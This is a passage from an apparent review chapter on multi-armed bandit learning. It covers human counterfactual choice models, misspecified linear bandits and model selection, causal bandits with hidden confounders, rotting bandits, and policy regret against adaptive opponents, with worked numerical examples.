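Suppose all the values are 0.5, the learning rate is 0.3 and ω is 0.7. The person chooses A over B and A gives a reward, so S(A) and R(B) both rise to 0.65. If the next round offers B and C, the value of picking C is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.545, while the value of picking B is 0.5. If A had given no reward, R(B) would have fallen to 0.35 and the value of picking C would be 0.455. So a reward for A makes the person less likely to pick B, as in the data.

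The model still includes a reversal, but it happens during choice rather than learning. Which card wins depends only on the difference between the two sums, which is equivalent to giving each card a score of ω · S − (1 − ω) · R and picking the higher. Unlike the mirrored update, this model keeps the two kinds of evidence separate. In a mirrored learner, each new rejection overwrites part of what the person learned by choosing the card, whereas here S(B) changes only when the person chooses B. Keeping separate records fits people's choices better.

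The margin over the mirrored model is narrow, though, at 35.2 with a standard error of 16.1, just past the usual threshold of two standard errors. None of the models predicts choices much better than chance. Averaged over some 34,000 choices, the select-reject model gave about 52.3% probability to the option people chose, compared with 52.1% for the baseline and 50% for a coin flip. The evidence for some kind of inverse updating is stronger than the evidence for this particular version. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* extracted a related strategy for a drifting four-option task from very small neural networks. In that strategy, each reward also changes the values of the unchosen options, depending on how the reward compares with a separate reference point.

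Whether people would fall into the trap of the two good options depends on the model. Under the select-reject rule with only two cards, a person rejects B exactly when they select A. S(A) and R(B) therefore stay equal, ω drops out, and the person behaves like an ordinary learner who will find the better card. A person who used the mirrored update could get stuck on the worse card. With four cards, the select-reject rule does cause errors, because R(B) averages the rewards of whichever cards the person chose over B, so B loses value when those cards paid well.

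The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Participants chose the better card only 57% to 58% of the time, and the more accurate ones relied more on each card's own record (a higher ω). The correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, and it does not show that people would improve if they stopped using the reject values.

### Later studies

People can extend the value they infer for a rejected option to other options in the same category. Steimer (2026), in *Exploring how counterfactual thinking and memory influences decisions*, describes an experiment by Xinyue Li, Zimeng Wang and Akram Bakkour in which people chose between pictures from different categories, such as a fruit and a vegetable. They then learned whether the chosen picture would go on a valuable stamp or a worthless one. When they later chose between new pictures, they tended to avoid the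 rejected picture's category if the chosen picture had turned out to be valuable, and to favour it if the chosen picture had turned out to be worthless.

Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022), in *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, found a weaker sign of inverse updating in a task with independent rewards. Two options each paid 64 points on average, but during learning one was always paired with an option worth 54 and the other with one worth 44. A group of 35 people saw only the outcomes of their own choices. When they then had to choose between the two equal options, 65% at first preferred the one that had been paired with the 44-point option. Over all four times they faced this choice, the preference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083).

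A version of the one-prediction-error rule, which came third of four in the card task, fitted best here. The preference is consistent with both accounts, because the select-reject model gives the option with the poorer partner a lower value for being rejected and so also favors it.

In *Social context affects policy and counterfactual learning in a two-armed bandit task*, Trudel, Farkas and colleagues (2025) fitted a model that moves the unchosen option's estimate towards the reward the person received, not away from it. In their task, 98 people repeatedly entrusted 100 points to one of two partners, who returned some of them, or played two slot machines with identical payoffs. The learning rate for the unchosen option was 0.06 for the machines and 0.09 for partners whom participants believed to be human, compared with about 0.7 for the chosen option. Trudel and colleagues suggest that people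 imagined the unchosen partner trying to match the other's offer. They report no comparison with a model that moves the estimate the other way, so the result does not rule out mirroring in this task.

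## When the assumed relation between options is wrong

A learner that relies on an assumed relation between options can become certain of a wrong estimate for an option it never tries, even when there are only two.

Suppose a learner assumes that each option's mean reward is θ·x, where x is the option's single feature and θ is an unknown weight shared by all options. Option 1 has x = 1 and a true mean of 0.5, and option 2 has x = 2 and a true mean of 0.4. No single θ fits both, because the first mean requires θ = 0.5 and the second requires θ = 0.2.

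The learner makes the correct linear update described earlier and picks the option with the highest estimate plus bonus. The estimate and the bonus are both proportional to x, so option 2's upper confidence bound is twice option 1's whenever the bounds are positive. The learner therefore picks option 2, sees rewards that average 0.4, and its estimate of θ settles at 0.2. It now values option 2 correctly at 0.4 but option 1 wrongly at 0.2. It never goes back to option 1, and it loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

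Under ordinary UCB, option 1's bonus would stay large until the learner tried it. Here, each pick of option 2 shrinks option 1's bonus as well. Because its feature is twice as large, one pick of option 2 reduces the uncertainty about θ as much as four picks of option 1 would. If the noise and the learner's initial uncertainty about θ both have variance 1, its belief about option 1 develops like this on average:

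| Picks of option 2 | Estimate of option 1 (true mean 0.5) | Standard deviation | Estimate plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.21 |

After 10,000 rounds the estimate is 60 standard deviations below the true mean, and the learner has never picked option 1.

Forcing the learner to explore would not help, because every positive θ puts option 2 first. If it picked both options equally often, θ would settle at 0.26, and the estimates would be 0.26 and 0.52. If it picked only option 1, θ would settle at 0.5, and the estimates would be 0.5 and 1.0. The mirrored learner with two good options, by contrast, could escape its trap by exploring enough.

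### How errors in the relation become regret

The usual measure of misspecification is ε, the largest error for any option under the best possible weights. This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-greedy. In the example, the best θ is 0.3, which predicts 0.3 and 0.6, so ε is 0.2.

The problem extends beyond one algorithm. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that any learner with regret of order d√T on every linear problem with d features must have regret that grows linearly with T on some problem where a single option breaks the relation. A learner can only reach such low regret by leaving most options almost untried, so it is unlikely to notice if one of them is the best.

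Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, show how the damage depends on ε. Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it tries a well-chosen set of options, fits the weights, and drops the options that look clearly worse than the best. Ignoring logarithms, its regret with a very large number of options is of order

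d√T + ε√d·T.

The d√T term is the standard regret rate when the relation is truly linear, and the ε√d·T term is the added regret from the errors. The algorithm does not need ε as an input, although supplying it would remove a logarithmic factor from the second term.

The factor √d arises because estimates for untried options combine the errors of several tried ones. In the earlier example with three articles, the sport article's mean was 1.25 times the mixed article's minus 0.75 times the technology article's. Suppose the mixed article's mean is 0.05 above the linear prediction and the technology article's is 0.05 below it. The sport estimate is then too high by 1.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1, twice the error in either article. If the options to try are chosen well, the errors grow by a factor of about √d at most.

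For 10,000 options and 20 features, the linear guarantee is about 20√T + 4.5εT, and the ordinary bandit rate is 100√T. The linear guarantee becomes worse than the ordinary rate after about 32,000 rounds if ε = 0.1, and after about 3.2 million if ε = 0.01.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that the extra factor is unavoidable when there are very many options. With enough features, thousands of options can have feature lists that are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose one hidden option gives a reward of δ and all the others give 0. Weights that point towards the hidden option predict δ for it and close to 0 for the rest, so every prediction is correct to within ε. But trying a wrong option only rules out that option, so the learner has to test them one at a time. The reward δ can be as large as ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln K)). With 10,000 options, 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, that is 0.37,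 and the learner loses this amount in each of about 5,000 rounds before finding the hidden option.

In this construction, the loss stops growing once the learner has had time to try every option, so a learner with few options and a long run can do better by ignoring the features. A learner that can't try every option has to accept a less exact answer. Lattimore and colleagues show that, without noise, trying about 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 options is enough to find one within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With d = 20 features and ε = 0.01, the learner tries about 104 options, no matter how many there are, and finds one within 0.15 of the best. Getting within about ε of the best can require trying nearly every option.

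### A bonus that allows for the error

The phased algorithm needs a fixed set of options. When the set changes from round to round, LinUCB is the natural choice, but Lattimore and colleagues show that it can fail badly even if ε is small.

One example has a million rounds, two features, true weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and ε = 0.1. The learner has only one option in each of the first 500,000 rounds. In odd rounds, that option has features (0.1, 0), and its reward is −0.05 instead of the 0.05 given by the true weights. In even rounds, it has features (0, 0.1), and its reward is 0.05 instead of −0.05. The learner infers weights of −0.5 and 0.5, which have the opposite signs from the true weights.

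In the remaining 500,000 rounds, the learner chooses between an option with features (2, 1), which gives a reward of 0.5, and an option with features (0, 0), which gives 0. It estimates the better option's reward at −0.5. The exploration bonus for that option has shrunk to about 0.37, so its upper confidence bound is −0.13 and the learner picks the other option. Because that option's features are both 0, its rewards never change the weights. The learner therefore gets 0.5 less reward in each of these rounds than the better option would give.

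The repair is to add the largest error that misspecification could have caused. For an option with features a, the extra bonus is

ε · Σ |aᵀV⁻¹xₛ|, summed over the past rounds s,

where xₛ is the feature list of the option picked in round s and V is the matrix from the linear update. Each term is the weight that one past reward has in the estimate for a, so the sum is the total error if every past reward was off by ε in the most harmful direction. In the example the extra bonus is 3.0. The upper confidence bound rises to about 2.9, the learner tries the better option, and its new rewards correct the weights. With this bonus, LinUCB's regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T again, but the learner has to know ε.

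Sometimes the learner does know how large the error in its assumed relation is. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026) study problems in which the options available in each round depend on those available in the previous round. They replace these changing sets with a fixed set of average options, which introduces an error. Their algorithm waits before using each reward, which makes this error shrink faster than 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. The errors add up to almost nothing over all the rounds, so the order of the regret doesn't change.

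### Wrong values that do no harm

A learner can choose well with wrong value estimates, as long as it ranks the best option first. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, ask when a wrong assumed relation still gives the right ranking. In one example, two options have features 3 and 1 and true means 20 and 18, and a linear model estimates each mean as θ times the feature. The best single θ misses each mean by 8.5, more than four times the gap between them. Yet a linear learner always prefers option 1, the better one.

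Each option has a θ that would fit it exactly. With one feature, the fitted θ is always a weighted average of these values, however the learner divides its rounds among the options.

| Features | True means | θ that fits option 1 | θ that fits option 2 | Option the learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 20 and 18 | 6.7 | 18 | Always option 1, the better one |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Always option 2, the worse one |
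| 1 and 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Whichever it has mostly picked |

The last row follows a counterexample by Ghosh and colleagues. If the learner has mostly picked option 1, θ is close to −0.5, so it values option 1 at −0.5 and option 2 at −1. It stays with option 1 and earns 1 less per round than it would with option 2. Their proof assumes that the learner starts with mostly option 1 picks. An optimistic learner would normally try option 2 first, estimate θ = 0.25 and stay with the better option.

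With d features, the same reasoning applies to groups of d options. Each group whose features are linearly independent has one set of weights that fits it exactly, and every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these sets. If all these sets rank the truly best option first, the learner will too, apart from errors caused by noise.

Suppose the sport article's mean is 1.0 and the technology article's is 0.2, so the linear relation predicts 0.92 for the mixed article. If the mixed article's true mean is 0.7, the weights fitted to any two of the articles rank sport first, so the error is harmless. If its true mean is 0.5, a site that has shown only the technology and mixed articles would estimate 0.475 for sport and prefer the mixed article.

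Banerjee and Gopalan prove that when the condition holds with some margin, LinUCB has regret of order d√T, and a learner that explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t has regret of order √T. Neither algorithm needs changes, and ε does not appear in either guarantee. This helps explain why crude models often lead to good choices. But a learner cannot use the result to check whether its model is safe, because checking the condition requires the true means of all the options. With 100 options and 20 features, there are also about 5 × 10²⁰ groups to check.

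Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, use a different condition, which limits each option's error according to how bad the option is. If M is the highest mean, μ(x) an option's true mean and f(x) its linear prediction, they require

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ρ · (M − μ(x)),

for some ρ below 1. The prediction has to be exact for the best option. For an option that is 0.5 worse than the best, it can be off by 0.1 if ρ is 0.2. A bad option can never look better than the best one, because its error is always smaller than its gap.

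The errors can then increase regret only by a constant factor. The linear model predicts a gap for each option that is at least 1 − ρ times the true gap, so the true loss from a pick is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the predicted loss. With ρ = 0.2, regret grows by at most a quarter. The 0.5 and 0.4 example violates the condition because a prediction of 0.5 for option 1 means a prediction of 1.0 for option 2, which is off by 0.6 when the true gap is only 0.1.

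For LinUCB, the proof allows ρ to be at most about 1/(8d√(ln T)). Liu and colleagues point out that 1/√(ln T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of error in most practical cases, but this ignores the factor 8d. With 20 features the limit is about 0.001, so the proof requires the prediction for an option 0.5 worse than the best to be off by less than 0.001. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves a much higher limit for a phased elimination algorithm. It allows ρ to be of order 1/√d however long the run is, which is about 0.2 for 20 features, ignoring constants.

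### Testing the relation

If the learner doesn't know whether the relation holds, it can test it first. The Robust Linear Bandit (RLB) algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. It picks d + 1 options, k times each.
2. It fits the weights to d of them and uses these weights to predict a range for the mean of the remaining one.
3. It compares this range with the range that the remaining option's own rewards suggest. If the two overlap, it uses the linear algorithm OFUL for the rest of the run. If they don't, it ignores the features and uses UCB.

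In the example with means of 0.5 and 0.4, the mean predicted for option 2 from option 1's rewards is 1.0, but option 2's own rewards average 0.4. If rewards are 0 or 1, this difference is about three standard errors after 30 picks of each option. Those picks lose about 3 in reward compared with always picking option 1, and UCB then finds the better option.

RLB can choose the wrong algorithm if its test includes too few picks of each option. Ghosh and colleagues tried RLB on ratings from Yahoo's search engine, which they grouped into 500 options with 50 features. The average rating was 1.13, and the best linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst. With 70 picks per tested option, RLB correctly switched to UCB, but the test took 3,570 rounds and produced a lot of regret. With 10 picks, the ranges were so wide that they overlapped, so RLB chose OFUL and had high regret for the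 rest of the run.

A more serious weakness is that the test covers only d + 1 options. If one of 500 options breaks the relation, a test of 51 options misses it about 90% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that a random set of d + 1 options reveals the error with probability at least 1 − β. Their regret bound still contains a term of order βT, so the bound grows more slowly than T only if β is practically zero.

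No test can confirm that the assumed relation holds for every option without trying them all. Unless the learner knows a limit on how wrong the relation can be, an untried option could have any value, whatever rewards the tried options gave.

The test can also reject a useful relation. Suppose the options have features 3 and 1 and mean rewards 20 and 18. A linear model fitted to option 1 predicts 6.7 for option 2. Because the actual mean is 18, the test triggers a switch to UCB, although the linear learner would have picked the better option all along.

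### Letting a master algorithm choose

RLB decides only once, whereas a master algorithm keeps choosing between learners throughout the run, treating each learner as an option. In each round, the master picks a learner, the learner picks an option, and the master uses the reward to update its estimate of how good that learner is.

A learner improves only when the master picks it. If the master picks the right learner in 1% of rounds, that learner gets 1% of the data and may look worse than another learner that learned quickly and then stopped improving. The right learner's regret can be up to ten times what it would have been if it had run alone.

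Corral, a master algorithm from 2017, is designed for this problem. It uses importance weighting, as Exp3 does, but gives each learner its own learning rate. Whenever a learner's probability of being chosen falls to a new low, Corral raises that learner's rate slightly, so that later good results restore its probability faster.

The original version also passed importance-weighted rewards to the learners, so each learner had to be modified to handle them. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a wrapper that works for almost any learner. Each time the master picks a learner, the learner plays two rounds. In one, it makes its normal choice and learns from the reward. In the other, it repeats the rule it was using at a randomly chosen earlier point, and only this reward goes to the master. The expected loss in the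 repeated round is the learner's average loss so far. This average falls as the learner improves, so the feedback to the master improves steadily instead of being erratic.

Pacchiano and colleagues use Corral to remove the need to know ε. They run several copies of the corrected LinUCB, each with a guess at ε twice as large as the previous copy's. The combined regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T, ignoring logarithms, even when the set of options changes. Lattimore and colleagues had left this as an open question.

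Corral can also choose between a linear learner and UCB, which is useful when the assumed relation may be completely wrong. If a learner's regret over T rounds is c√T when run alone, Corral's regret bound with that learner is roughly 1/η + c²Tη, where η is Corral's starting learning rate. The value of c is d for a linear learner with d features and √K for UCB with K options. The table uses d = 5, K = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, and ignores constants and logarithms.

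| Learner | Relation is linear | Options are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear learner alone | 5,000 | No useful guarantee |
| UCB alone | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| Corral, η = 1/5,000 | 10,000 | 205,000 |
| Corral, η = 1/32,000 | 32,800 | 63,300 |

With the higher η, Corral keeps most of the benefit of a true linear relation but performs badly if the options are unrelated. The lower η is safe in both cases, but Corral then does no better than UCB alone on the linear problem.

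*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) applies the same pairing when the number of relevant features is unknown. The learner uses shortened feature lists to save effort, but shortening them can break the linear relation. Some of its options are mixtures that it builds as it goes, and these are never misspecified, so Corral chooses between LinUCB on the shortened lists and UCB on the mixtures. This algorithm is less practical than the simpler version, which assumes that the relation stays linear after shortening.

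Choosing between learners can itself add regret. Pacchiano and colleagues construct a case in which one of two learners has no regret, yet any master has regret of at least order √T/log T. The two learners' rewards become more alike over time, so the master can never identify the better one with certainty. A learner with bounded regret, such as C-UCB with only one competitive option, can therefore lose that advantage when a master has to choose it.

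### No learner can be best in both cases

The trade-off in the table is not a peculiarity of Corral. Pacchiano and colleagues state a lower bound, which they take from a textbook on bandits. For any learner there is a linear problem with one feature and an ordinary problem with K options such that

(regret on the linear problem) × (regret on the ordinary problem) ≥ T(K − 1)e⁻².

With a million rounds and 1,001 options, the right side is about 135 million. A learner with regret of 1,000 on the linear problem must have regret of at least 135,000 on the ordinary one, compared with about 32,000 at the ordinary bandit rate, √(KT).

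For example, suppose option 1 has a feature of 1, the other 1,000 options have a feature of 0, θ = 0.5, and the noise has variance 1. Option 1 then has a mean reward of 0.5, and the others have a mean of 0. Each wrong pick adds 0.5 to the regret, so a regret of 1,000 allows 2,000 wrong picks, or an average of two for each wrong option. At least one of these options is therefore picked no more than twice on average.

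If we change only that option so that its mean reward is 1, it becomes the best. The learner can detect the change only through the option's own rewards, and two rewards are weak evidence when the noise is as large as the difference. A standard inequality from information theory implies that, with a probability of at least 0.32, the learner still chooses option 1 in at least 90% of rounds. Each of those 900,000 rounds adds 0.5 to the regret, so the expected regret is at least 144,000, slightly more than the general formula requires.

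The same formula shows how much the learner would have to give up in order to be safe:

| Regret on the linear problem | Lowest possible regret on the ordinary problem |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135,000 |
| 4,300 | 32,000 |
| 11,600 | 11,600 |

These are lower bounds, and known algorithms may not reach them. But they show that no learner can get both the full benefit of a linear relation when it holds and the ordinary bandit rate when it doesn't. The designer has to decide in advance how much to rely on the relation, and can't leave that decision to the rewards the learner observes.

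## Hidden causes and rewards that depend on being chosen

A learner that assumes no formula linking its options can still draw wrong conclusions from any amount of accurate data if a hidden cause affects both the choices and the rewards, or if choosing an option changes its reward. Whether data on one option apply to another depends on the causal relationships between the variables, and a learner that knows these relationships can learn a lot without trying every option.

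### Learning from factors the learner did not set

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) describes a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can do nothing or fix one of these factors at one of its values, for example with heat lamps or irrigation. Fixing a factor is called an intervention, and the weather determines the factors she doesn't fix. At the end of the season she sees the values of all three along with the yield.

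Suppose a farmer can fix any one of N factors at either of two values, which gives her 2N possible interventions. If the factors vary independently and each affects the yield directly, she learns as much about irrigation from a season in which the soil happened to be wet as from one in which she watered it. When she does nothing for a season, she learns about N interventions at once, because fixing any one factor at the value it took would have changed nothing.

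The parallel bandit algorithm uses this in four steps:

1. It does nothing for the first half of the rounds. For each intervention, it averages the rewards from rounds in which the factor took that value by itself.
2. It lists the interventions whose values came up too rarely.
3. It divides the second half of the rounds evenly among those interventions.
4. It recommends the intervention with the highest average reward.

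Suppose there are 50 factors and 1,000 rounds. For 45 factors, each of the two values occurs half the time, and for the other five, one value occurs in only 1% of rounds. If the learner doesn't intervene for the first 500 rounds, it gets about 250 observations for each of the 90 interventions on the balanced factors, 495 for each of the five that set a common value, and 5 for each of the five that set a rare value. It can then spend the other 500 rounds on the five rare interventions, which adds 100 observations of each. A learner that ignored the factors and tried all 100 interventions equally often would have 10 observations of each.

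Lattimore and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by a number m, which replaces N. It is the smallest whole number, from 2 upwards, such that at most m factors have a value with probability below 1/m. In the example, m is 5. If all the factors are balanced, m is 2, and if every factor always takes the same value, m is N.

They measure success by simple regret, the gap between the best option's mean reward and that of the option the learner recommends at the end. Reward lost before the recommendation doesn't count. The algorithm's simple regret is of order √(m/T), ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. Algorithms that ignore the factors can do no better than √(N/T), which is about three times as large in the example.

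In simulations, the causal algorithm's regret grew roughly as √m, while a standard algorithm's stayed the same. The standard algorithm caught up when m was close to N, because it drops poor options early, whereas the causal one allocates its trials regardless of the rewards. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (2019) proves a lower bound on total regret that explains why trying every intervention separately can lead to very high regret.

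### When the circumstances differ

The shortcut fails if the factors are not independent. Suppose half of all seasons are cool and half are hot, and the soil is naturally wet in 80% of cool seasons and 20% of hot ones. With wet soil, the crop succeeds in 80% of cool seasons and 50% of hot ones. Of the naturally wet seasons, 80% are cool, so the crop succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of them. If the farmer watered the soil every season, the crop would succeed in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of seasons.

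Temperature is a confounder here because it affects both the soil and the crop. A farmer who records it can correct the error by averaging cool and hot seasons separately, then giving the two averages equal weight. For general causal graphs, Lattimore and colleagues use a form of importance weighting that multiplies each reward by the probability of the observed conditions under a given intervention, divided by their probability under the learner's own mix of choices. As with ordinary importance weighting, the learner must know these probabilities, and it can't learn how a wet, hot season turns out if none ever occurs.

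If nobody records the confounder, the correction is impossible. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example of a clinic with two treatments. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. In one version of the example, these are the recovery rates:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose doctors chose it | 0% | 37.5% |
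| All patients, if everyone received it | 40% | 30% |

The oldest patients don't recover under either treatment, so treatment 0 looks useless in the clinic's records even though it is the better one. More records of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain. A learner that assigns treatments at random with known probabilities avoids this error because age then doesn't affect who gets which treatment.

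### A casino where random choices are not enough

Randomising gives each option's correct mean, but the means may not be enough to find the best way to choose. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has found that two things predict which machine a gambler will play: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The gamblers don't know about this pattern, and the machines adjust their payouts to exploit it:

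| Gambler | Machines | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors send gamblers to machines at random. These gamblers win 30% of the time on either machine, so the casino passes inspection.

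Gamblers who always play the machine they are not inclined to play would win 45% of the time. The random trial hides this because it mixes the two kinds of gambler:

| | Plays M1 | Plays M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to M1 | 15% | 45% |
| Inclined to M2 | 45% | 15% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

A 15% win rate on M2 among people inclined to play it is therefore a poor guide to what M2 would pay someone about to play M1.

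Under the definition of regret used so far, a standard bandit algorithm has zero regret here, because both machines have a mean of 0.3. But it earns 0.15 less per round than the rule of going against one's inclination. More exploration doesn't help, since the algorithm estimates both means correctly and they are equal.

### Conditioning on the intended choice

A gambler who can't see the hidden causes can still use the inclination those causes produce. The gambler pauses before playing, notes which machine they were about to choose, and treats that intention as information about the current round.

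Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build this into an algorithm called Ctf-UCB, which keeps a separate average and count for every pair of intended and actual choices. In each round it does the following:

1. It receives the intended choice.
2. It computes the usual upper confidence bound for every option, using only earlier rounds with the same intention.
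3. It picks the option with the highest bound, whether or not that was the intended one.
4. It uses the reward to update the average for that pair only.

Suppose the intention has been M1 in 100 rounds. Ctf-UCB played M1 in 30 of them, with an average reward of 0.15, and M2 in 70, with an average of 0.45. The upper confidence bounds are 0.70 for M1 and 0.81 for M2, so Ctf-UCB plays M2.

With K options, there are K² averages to learn instead of K. The regret bound is of order K√(T log T), √K times the usual bound for UCB, but this regret is measured against the best rule for using the intention instead of the best single option.

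In simulations of the casino, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, Ctf-UCB had significantly lower regret than standard UCB, whose regret grew linearly. At 0.15 per round, standard UCB would lose about 150 per run. The paper also states that a learner that ignores intentions can lose at least 0.5 per round, and it refers to the casino for the construction. But a loss of 0.5 would require machines that always pay people who go against their inclination and never pay people who follow it, and the casino's payouts are less extreme.

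The 2015 paper gives exact figures for three versions of Thompson sampling, again over 1,000 rounds. It also tests a second set of payouts, where M1 looks better in the casino's records but M2 looks better in a random trial.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret with the second set of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intention | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Uses the intention | 11.0 | 13.4 |
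| Uses the intention and other gamblers' records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Other gamblers' records give the win rate for following an inclination, so the learner only has to find the win rate for going against one.

Adding the inspectors' data helps further. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) uses the fact that a machine's average win rate in a random trial is the weighted average of its win rates under each intention. For M1, 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × w, where w is M1's win rate for people inclined to M2, so w is 0.45. With two machines, the learner can fill in the whole table before it starts playing.

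With four machines, the learner has to discover some of the win rates itself, but each reward from a machine also helps it estimate the win rates under intentions it has not tried with that machine. Suppose a machine wins 40% of the time in a random trial and the four intentions are equally common. If its win rates under three of them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the fourth must be 4 × 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.6. Forney and colleagues' learner, which makes such updates, had a regret of 42 over 3,000 rounds, compared with 65 for a learner that used intentions and other gamblers' records but not the random trial. The calculation is valid only if the other gamblers have the same inclinations as the learner in the same circumstances.

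The method also needs a person whose inclinations respond to things the algorithm can't observe, such as a doctor with a first instinct about a patient, because a bandit algorithm has no inclinations of its own. If that instinct is unrelated to the hidden causes, the algorithm splits its data K ways without any benefit. The way people form intentions must also stay the same. If gamblers got so used to going against their first impulse that the other machine became their first impulse, the win rates in the table would swap, and Ctf-UCB would use its old averages and send them to the wrong machine.

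### Options that wear out

A reward can also change because the learner picked the option. In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) study options whose mean reward falls the more times the learner picks them, as may happen with an advertisement that people have seen too often.

Suppose headline A always has a click rate of 50%. Headline B starts at 60% but loses 0.04 percentage points each time the site shows it. The site shows A to its first 1,000 visitors and learns whether each of them would have clicked on B. Because the site never shows B, its click rate stays at 60%, and its forgone outcomes average 60%.

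| Policy for the 1,000 visitors | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Always A | 500 |
| Always B, judging by its forgone outcomes | 600 |
| Always B, in fact | 400 |
| B for the first 250 visitors, then A | 513 |

Each forgone outcome correctly shows what would have happened if the site had shown B to that one visitor. But always showing B would have lowered its reward, so the average of those outcomes is far higher than what that policy would have earned.

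The same record also makes the site slow to stop showing B after switching to it. If the site picks the headline with the higher plain average, the 1,000 fresh outcomes keep B's average above 0.5 for another 1,000 showings. By then, B's click rate has dropped to 20%. B was the better headline for only the first 250 of those showings, and the site lost about 112 clicks over the other 750. A learner in this situation should rely on recent rewards.

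If rewards fall only with use, a learner that knows every option's current mean does best by always picking the highest, as *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) notes. This strategy can fail if some options decline with use and others with time. Suppose option 1 gives a reward of 1 for its first 500 picks and then nothing, while option 2 gives 0.6 until round 500 and then nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, always picking the higher current reward yields 500. Picking option 2 for the first 500 rounds and option 1 for the rest yields 300 + 500 = 800. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that the greedy choice can fail on such mixtures even when the learner knows the current means. The best current choice depends on how the options will decline later, which the learner cannot determine from past outcomes.

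### Opponents who react

Rewards can also depend on past choices because someone else responds to them. Suppose a shop sets a high or a low price each week, and its rival always copies the shop's price from the week before. The shop's weekly profit is:

| Shop's price | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Low | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The shop can see its rival's price, so it can calculate exactly what the other price would have earned that week. The low price always earns more in this comparison, so both follow the leader and Hedge settle on it. The rival then charges the low price too, and the shop earns 0.3 a week. If the shop had always charged the high price, it would have earned 0.6 a week, or 3,000 more over 10,000 weeks.

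Standard regret doesn't register this loss. In each week when the rival's price is low, the high price would have earned only 0.1, so the shop seems to have chosen well. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the standard comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret instead:

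policy regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

Here rₜ is the reward in round t as a function of all the choices up to that round, so the first term is what the best single option would have earned if it had been chosen in every round, with the opponent reacting to it. The shop's policy regret is about 0.3 a week.

Their remedy is to make each choice for several rounds in a row and learn only from the average reward over those rounds. If the shop keeps each price for ten weeks, only the first week of a block reflects the previous price. A block of high prices after a block of low ones averages (0.1 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.55, and a block of low prices after a block of high ones averages (0.9 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.36. The shop can now tell that the high price is better.

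This works for any opponent that remembers a limited number of past choices, but it slows learning. With Exp3, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The shop must also ignore the forgone outcomes, because in every week of a high-price block, a low price would have earned more that week. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) shows that side information helps if it reveals the result of a whole sequence of m choices, where m is the length of the opponent's memory.

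No method works against every opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner's first choice determines all later rewards, with every option paying 0 if that choice was A and 1 otherwise. The forgone outcomes then match the rewards received in every later round, so a learner that started with A has no standard regret and sees no sign of a mistake, yet it earns 1 less per round than if it had always picked B.

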